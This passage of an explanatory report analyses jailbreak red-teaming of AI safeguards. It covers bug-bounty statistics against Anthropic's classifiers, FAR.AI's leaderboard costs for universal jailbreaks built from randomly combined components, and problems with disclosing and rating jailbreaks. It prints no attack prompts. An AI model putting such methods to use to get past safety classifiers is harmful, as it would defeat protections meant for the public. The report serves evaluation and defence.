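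The three later systems all read the request and the answer together, and pooling their results gives somewhat stronger evidence that they are better than the first. Together they had 8 findings in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the first, so few findings would occur only about 4% or 5% of the time.

Both calculations assume independence, which is unlikely to hold. One person may send thousands of related queries while working on a single idea, so a campaign's result may depend on whether a few very skilled people took part. Conditions also changed between campaigns. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, supplied sample questions with their grading schemes and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. The systems also protected different chatbots. Some of these changes probably helped the attackers and others may have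 discouraged partial findings, so the direction of the bias in the comparison is unknown.

Universal jailbreaks followed a similar pattern. Participants found four that got all eight questions answered at half detail against the first generation, after an average of 27 hours' work, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the chain of two separate classifiers in more than half a million queries, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

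No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. That is a good result for that much effort, but the history of the intermediate system is a reason to wait until people with better tools have looked for one before concluding that none exists.

### The cost of breaking a whole system

Companies test their own systems under their own rules, so their results are rarely comparable. FAR.AI compared four chatbots in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). It attacked them under the same conditions and estimated the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

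An attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked across every domain tested cost $58, and one for cyber attacks alone cost $24. Attacking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one by the same method would probably cost more than $14,000.

A program generated the attacks by combining basic components at random. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report, FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen with expert guidance. Where none worked, the report gives a statistical lower limit on the cost of finding one that does. The rule of 3/n can give such a limit. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.3% of all combinations do, so a random search would need at least about 330 tries on average. At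 $10 a try, the limit would be $3,300. A longer test without a success would raise the limit even if the chatbot stayed the same.

The dollar figures are also based on an attacker who combines components blindly. On some models, expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI held back some attacks and says that a model without a known universal jailbreak is not certified as secure.

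FAR.AI's comparison covers whole systems of safeguards, which include classifiers, the training that makes a chatbot refuse, and monitors that read its reasoning. Its attacks had to get past whatever combination each company used. The gap between $58 and $14,000 is strong evidence that some companies protect their chatbots much better than others, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from classifiers. Their contribution could well differ between Anthropic and OpenAI, although both reached the same limit.

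In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies reports that his team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. The team has tested safeguards with most of the leading AI companies. More capable models weren't much harder to break. Scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, which suggests that the improvement came from work on safeguards.

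### Reporting and rating failures

Outside researchers find many of these failures, but they may have trouble reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which finds such failures and would benefit from better ways to report them. Researchers and companies may also disagree about how serious a jailbreak is.

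Anthropic has published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreak severity, which it is developing with partner organisations. The same document lists the kinds of cyber harm that Claude Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop and the kinds they are not. With such a list, an outside tester can tell whether the classifiers missed a text or Anthropic meant to let it through.

An agreed scale would also make test results easier to compare. FAR.AI calls an attack universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the requests in a domain, while Anthropic's strictest count requires answers to all eight questions with at least half the usual detail. An attack that answered seven of the eight would be universal under FAR.AI's rule but would not appear in Anthropic's strictest count.
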